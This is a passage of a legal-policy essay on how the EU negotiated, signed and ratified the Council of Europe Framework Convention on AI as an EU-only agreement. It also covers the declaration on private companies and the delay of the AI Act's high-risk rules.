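On 11 March, just before the final plenary, the EDPS (2024) publicly warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". The warning was unusual because the EDPS was part of the EU delegation. It objected that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently. It also argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the Committee of Ministers' instruction to draft an instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across all sectors. The EDPS was also "deeply concerned" that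 the draft banned nothing.

The negotiators defended the treaty's general wording by arguing that it had to accommodate countries with different legal systems. Hoxtell quotes Thomas Schneider, the committee's chair, as writing that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible". This is a fair defence of broad principles, but a weaker defence of leaving out bans. The December draft would have required countries to put in place mechanisms for a ban or moratorium on uses considered incompatible with human rights. The final text requires each country only to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium, and the drafters' commentary lets each country judge which uses are incompatible. The National Law Review reports that the Commission wanted the treaty to ban practices such as social scoring, so it appears to have lost on this point too.

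Civil society groups focused on the two exemptions. In AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), dated 5 March, a large coalition asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The coalition wrote that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and other organisations compared the planned national security exemption to the one in the AI Act in their *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*.

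The Council of Europe replied in its announcement of the treaty's adoption that the flexible rule on companies was "necessary because of the differences in legal systems around the world". Campaigners had already answered this argument in a letter to Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. They wrote that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The Commission's opt-out would have worked in much this way, but the United States had refused it.

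Some campaigners were less critical. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) called the draft a milestone and "a significant step forward", with a wider reach than the AI Act and a clearer focus on human rights.

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had to give an opinion before the treaty could be adopted, and it approved one unanimously in April. It called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to private actors. The drafters replied in their commentary, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. They explained that "addressing" risks means taking real measures, not merely acknowledging them, and that they expected countries that did not apply the full obligations to companies to develop their approaches over time. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the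 clause and placed her hopes in the reporting duty.

She was less willing to compromise on national security. The European Convention on Human Rights already lets governments restrict many rights for security reasons if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. A blanket exemption removes that test from the AI treaty, and countries do not have to report on how they use the exemption. She also pointed out that the Council of Europe, unlike the EU, has no limit on its powers in this area, so the EU's constitutional reason for keeping national security out of its own law did not apply to a Council of Europe treaty.

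The Council of Europe replied that countries "will be obliged to ensure" that their security activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This wording is firmer than that of the treaty, which only records an understanding that they do. In practice, the safeguard consists mostly of obligations that countries already had.

Ævarsdóttir's report proposed eleven amendments, including a narrower security exemption, a reference to human review of AI decisions, and protection for whistleblowers, which the Commission had supported in January. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 without any of the amendments.

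## Signature, ratification and how the EU applies the treaty, June 2024 to December 2026

Since 2022 the Commission and the member states had put off deciding which of them would join the treaty. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the treaty and set a signing ceremony for 5 September in Vilnius, which left them less than four months to decide.

*EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 8 July that the Commission and EU governments were clashing over who had the competence to sign. Most governments did not expect the EU to be ready to sign alongside the United States in early September.

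The Commission's legal position was stronger than it had been in 2022. The EU had adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, so the Commission could now rely on a law instead of a proposal. The treaty also didn't require countries to apply it to national security, the subject that most clearly belonged to the member states. To judge by what they later obtained, the member states were mainly concerned about influence, because if only the EU joined, none of them would have its own vote in the body overseeing the treaty.

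The Council authorised the signature in Decision 2024/2218 of 28 August, which the EU's Official Journal published the day before the signing ceremony. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová signed for the EU, and no member state signed at the ceremony. According to Eunews, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the signing by saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". That was an exaggeration, since the treaty does not require other countries to adopt the Act's bans or its pre-sale checks on high-risk systems.

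### The case for an EU-only agreement

Signing did not yet bind the EU. On 3 June 2025 the Commission asked the Council to conclude the treaty and explained why the EU should join alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applies the same test of exclusive competence as its 2022 request, but this time the Commission could compare two finished texts.

The Commission found that the convention and the AI Act matched closely. Both take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and both make duties depend on risk. Both also provide for record-keeping, supervised testing, complaints to an authority and notice to people who are dealing with a machine. The Commission added that both leave out military uses, national security and research. It therefore proposed Article 114, on which the AI Act mainly rests,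 as the legal basis. Its 2022 objection to naming that article no longer applied, because the text was now final.

The Commission was generous in matching some of the treaty to EU law. It called the treaty and the AI Act "fully aligned" in whom they cover, although the AI Act binds companies directly and the treaty lets each party choose whether to apply its main obligations to them. It also had to cite EU rules on online platforms and political advertising to cover the treaty's provisions on democratic processes. But the Court of Justice requires only that EU law cover an area "to a large extent", so these gaps are probably too small to defeat the Commission's claim that the EU could join alone. The national security exemption mattered more, because that claim would have been much harder to defend if the United States had succeeded in bringing security services into the treaty.

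In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the governments accepted that the EU has exclusive competence and that "only the Union should become a party". They also limited the precedent by requiring the EU to assess the division of powers again for any amendment to the treaty and for any future international agreement on AI.

### What the governments received in return

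The governments wanted the EU to have as much weight in the Conference of the Parties as its members would have had separately, so the decision commits the EU to seeking 27 votes.

If five other countries joined, the EU would hold 27 of 32 votes (84 percent) if it had 27 votes, or one of six (17 percent) if it had one. If all 20 of the other current signatories joined, 27 votes would still be a majority of the 47, and a single vote would be one of 21.

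Other countries have a reason to resist giving one party a permanent majority. The parties must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force, so a single objection could block the EU's request. Even with a majority, the EU could not amend the treaty alone, because amendments need every party's agreement. The extra votes would mainly help it with recommendations and procedure.

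If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission "should propose" that the member states join as well. The legal basis would be Article 2(1) TFEU, which allows the EU to empower its members to act in a field of exclusive EU competence. The member states would then join with the EU's permission rather than in their own right, so the Commission would not have to give up its legal position. The fallback also gives the EU leverage in the negotiation, because countries that refused it 27 votes might soon face 27 additional parties with a vote each.

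The governments obtained several other assurances:

- The Commission will invite each member state to send one representative to Conference meetings as part of the EU delegation.
- The Council must be involved in forming any EU position, "whatever its nature", and not only positions on acts with legal effects.
- The Commission should not discuss national security at the Conference or take a position on it.

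In practice the Commission would cast the votes, while the governments would have a large say in how it used them.

All these terms were already in the Commission's 2025 proposal, and the Council changed almost nothing. The Commission had probably accepted them to secure the 2024 signature. It was convinced of its exclusive competence, so it had little reason of its own to offer member states a way to join, and it described its proposal as following "the terms set out in Council Decision 2024/2218".

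### Parliament's consent and ratification

The EU could not conclude the treaty without the consent of the European Parliament, which could approve or reject the treaty but not amend it. Because the member states were not joining, no national parliament in the EU had to ratify the treaty, so the EU's membership depended on only this one parliamentary vote.

Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. According to the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, every voting member of the centre-right, Socialist, liberal and Green groups supported it. Two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, cast 81 of the 101 votes against. The European Conservatives and Reformists accounted for 63 of the 74 abstentions.

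The roll call does not record why members objected, and neither does the European Parliament's official summary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They may have disliked AI regulation, international oversight or the transfer of a national power to Brussels. Probably few of them thought the treaty too weak, as civil society groups had complained in 2024, because the political groups most likely to share that complaint backed it. All 47 Greens who voted and 42 of the 43 members of the Left were in favour.

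The Council adopted Decision 2026/1080 on 21 April. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

### The declaration on private companies

Article 3 of the convention required the EU to say how it would deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main obligations, to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It said it would do this by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws "may also apply".

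The declaration creates no new duties for companies in the EU. The AI Act already regulated them, and under Article 3 of Decision 2026/1080 the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through that Act and other relevant EU law. For the same reason, someone harmed by a company's AI system gets no new claim against that company. The declaration does add a promise to countries outside the EU. The EU will have to report to the Conference on how it has kept that promise, and the other parties can question its account.

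The promise is not very firm, because the EU may change its declaration at any time, but it would have to do so openly. If the EU repealed much of the AI Act and left the declaration in place, other parties could point to the contradiction.

Norway's declaration is broader than the EU's, because it covers "activities of private actors" without mentioning a particular law or market. The EU's wording does not mention companies that develop AI systems without marketing or using them, or European companies whose systems are sold and used only abroad. Ukraine instead declared that it would take "other appropriate measures".

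In its declaration, the EU also assumes that the AI Act and other EU laws together achieve what Chapters II to VI require. The Commission asserts this in general terms in its proposal but does not go through the obligations one by one. The Act's duties apply mainly to systems classed as high-risk, whereas the treaty covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU would have to rely largely on data protection and non-discrimination law for harmful systems outside the high-risk class.

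### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month.

On 23 October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The treaty cannot have entered into force by early December, because that required a fifth ratification by the end of August.

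An EU-only agreement makes the threshold harder to reach. The EU counts as one of the five required ratifications, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member state. It also ratifies in place of its 27 members, whose ratifications would have counted towards the three. In a mixed agreement, France, Germany and Spain could have met that requirement. As things stand, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

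As a fallback, member states can join the treaty themselves, but only if the EU fails to get its 27 votes, and the parties have until a year after entry into force to agree on voting rules. EU governments will therefore probably not be able to join in time for their ratifications to help bring the treaty into force.

All the governments that had pressed to limit the treaty's reach over companies have signed it, but none has ratified.

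| Signatory | Signed | Ratified by 23 October 2026 | Declaration on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Applies Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Other appropriate measures |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
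| Israel | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | None |

A country can wait until it ratifies to make its declaration, as the EU did, so these five countries are not in breach. But the United States and its allies have not yet said how they would treat companies, the question over which they held up the negotiations in January 2024. Hoxtell expected the treaty's value to depend partly on whether countries outside Europe ratified it. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are the only signatories from outside Europe, and none of them is bound by it.

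### The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules

While the EU was completing its ratification, it was postponing part of the AI Act, the law through which it intends to apply the treaty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union enacted the amendments as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which they signed on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply.

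The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, policing and public services. AI in regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

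The EU institutions knew about the delay when they ratified the treaty. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Parliament and the Council had already agreed on both dates before their talks of 28 April. Those talks broke down over how to treat AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May, eight days before the ceremony in Chișinău.

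Neither Decision 2026/1080 nor the recitals of the new regulation connect the delay with the treaty, so the delay's effect on the EU's obligations must be inferred. For now the EU is not in breach, because the treaty is not in force. If the fifth ratification came in January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May, leaving a gap of seven months before the first of the high-risk rules applied.

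The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to recruitment software until December 2027, and they may never apply to the system that rejected the job applicant in France from the earlier example. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. By postponing the rules, the legislators extended this exemption to software first sold in 2027. Until the rules apply, the applicant would depend mainly on data protection and equal treatment law.

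Public authorities are a greater difficulty, because the treaty's full obligations apply to them whatever a party declares about companies. Under the amended AI Act, the providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems comply. If the treaty enters into force before then, the EU will have to show that its other laws meet the treaty's requirements on documentation, risk management and remedies for those systems. The delay in setting up national authorities could cause a similar problem, because the treaty requires independent oversight and the Commission has said the EU will provide it through the AI Act's supervisory system.

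The EU would have a reasonable defence. The treaty's obligations are general and set no deadlines, and parties may adjust their measures to the severity of the risk. Much of the AI Act also applies already. Its original bans took effect in February 2025, and most of its transparency rules have applied since August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The new regulation also added bans that the treaty does not require. They have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

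Because of the word "exclusively", a member state that wanted to give people the treaty's safeguards sooner probably could not do so by passing its own implementing law. It would have to rely on whatever room existing EU law leaves for national rules, or wait for the AI Act's new dates.
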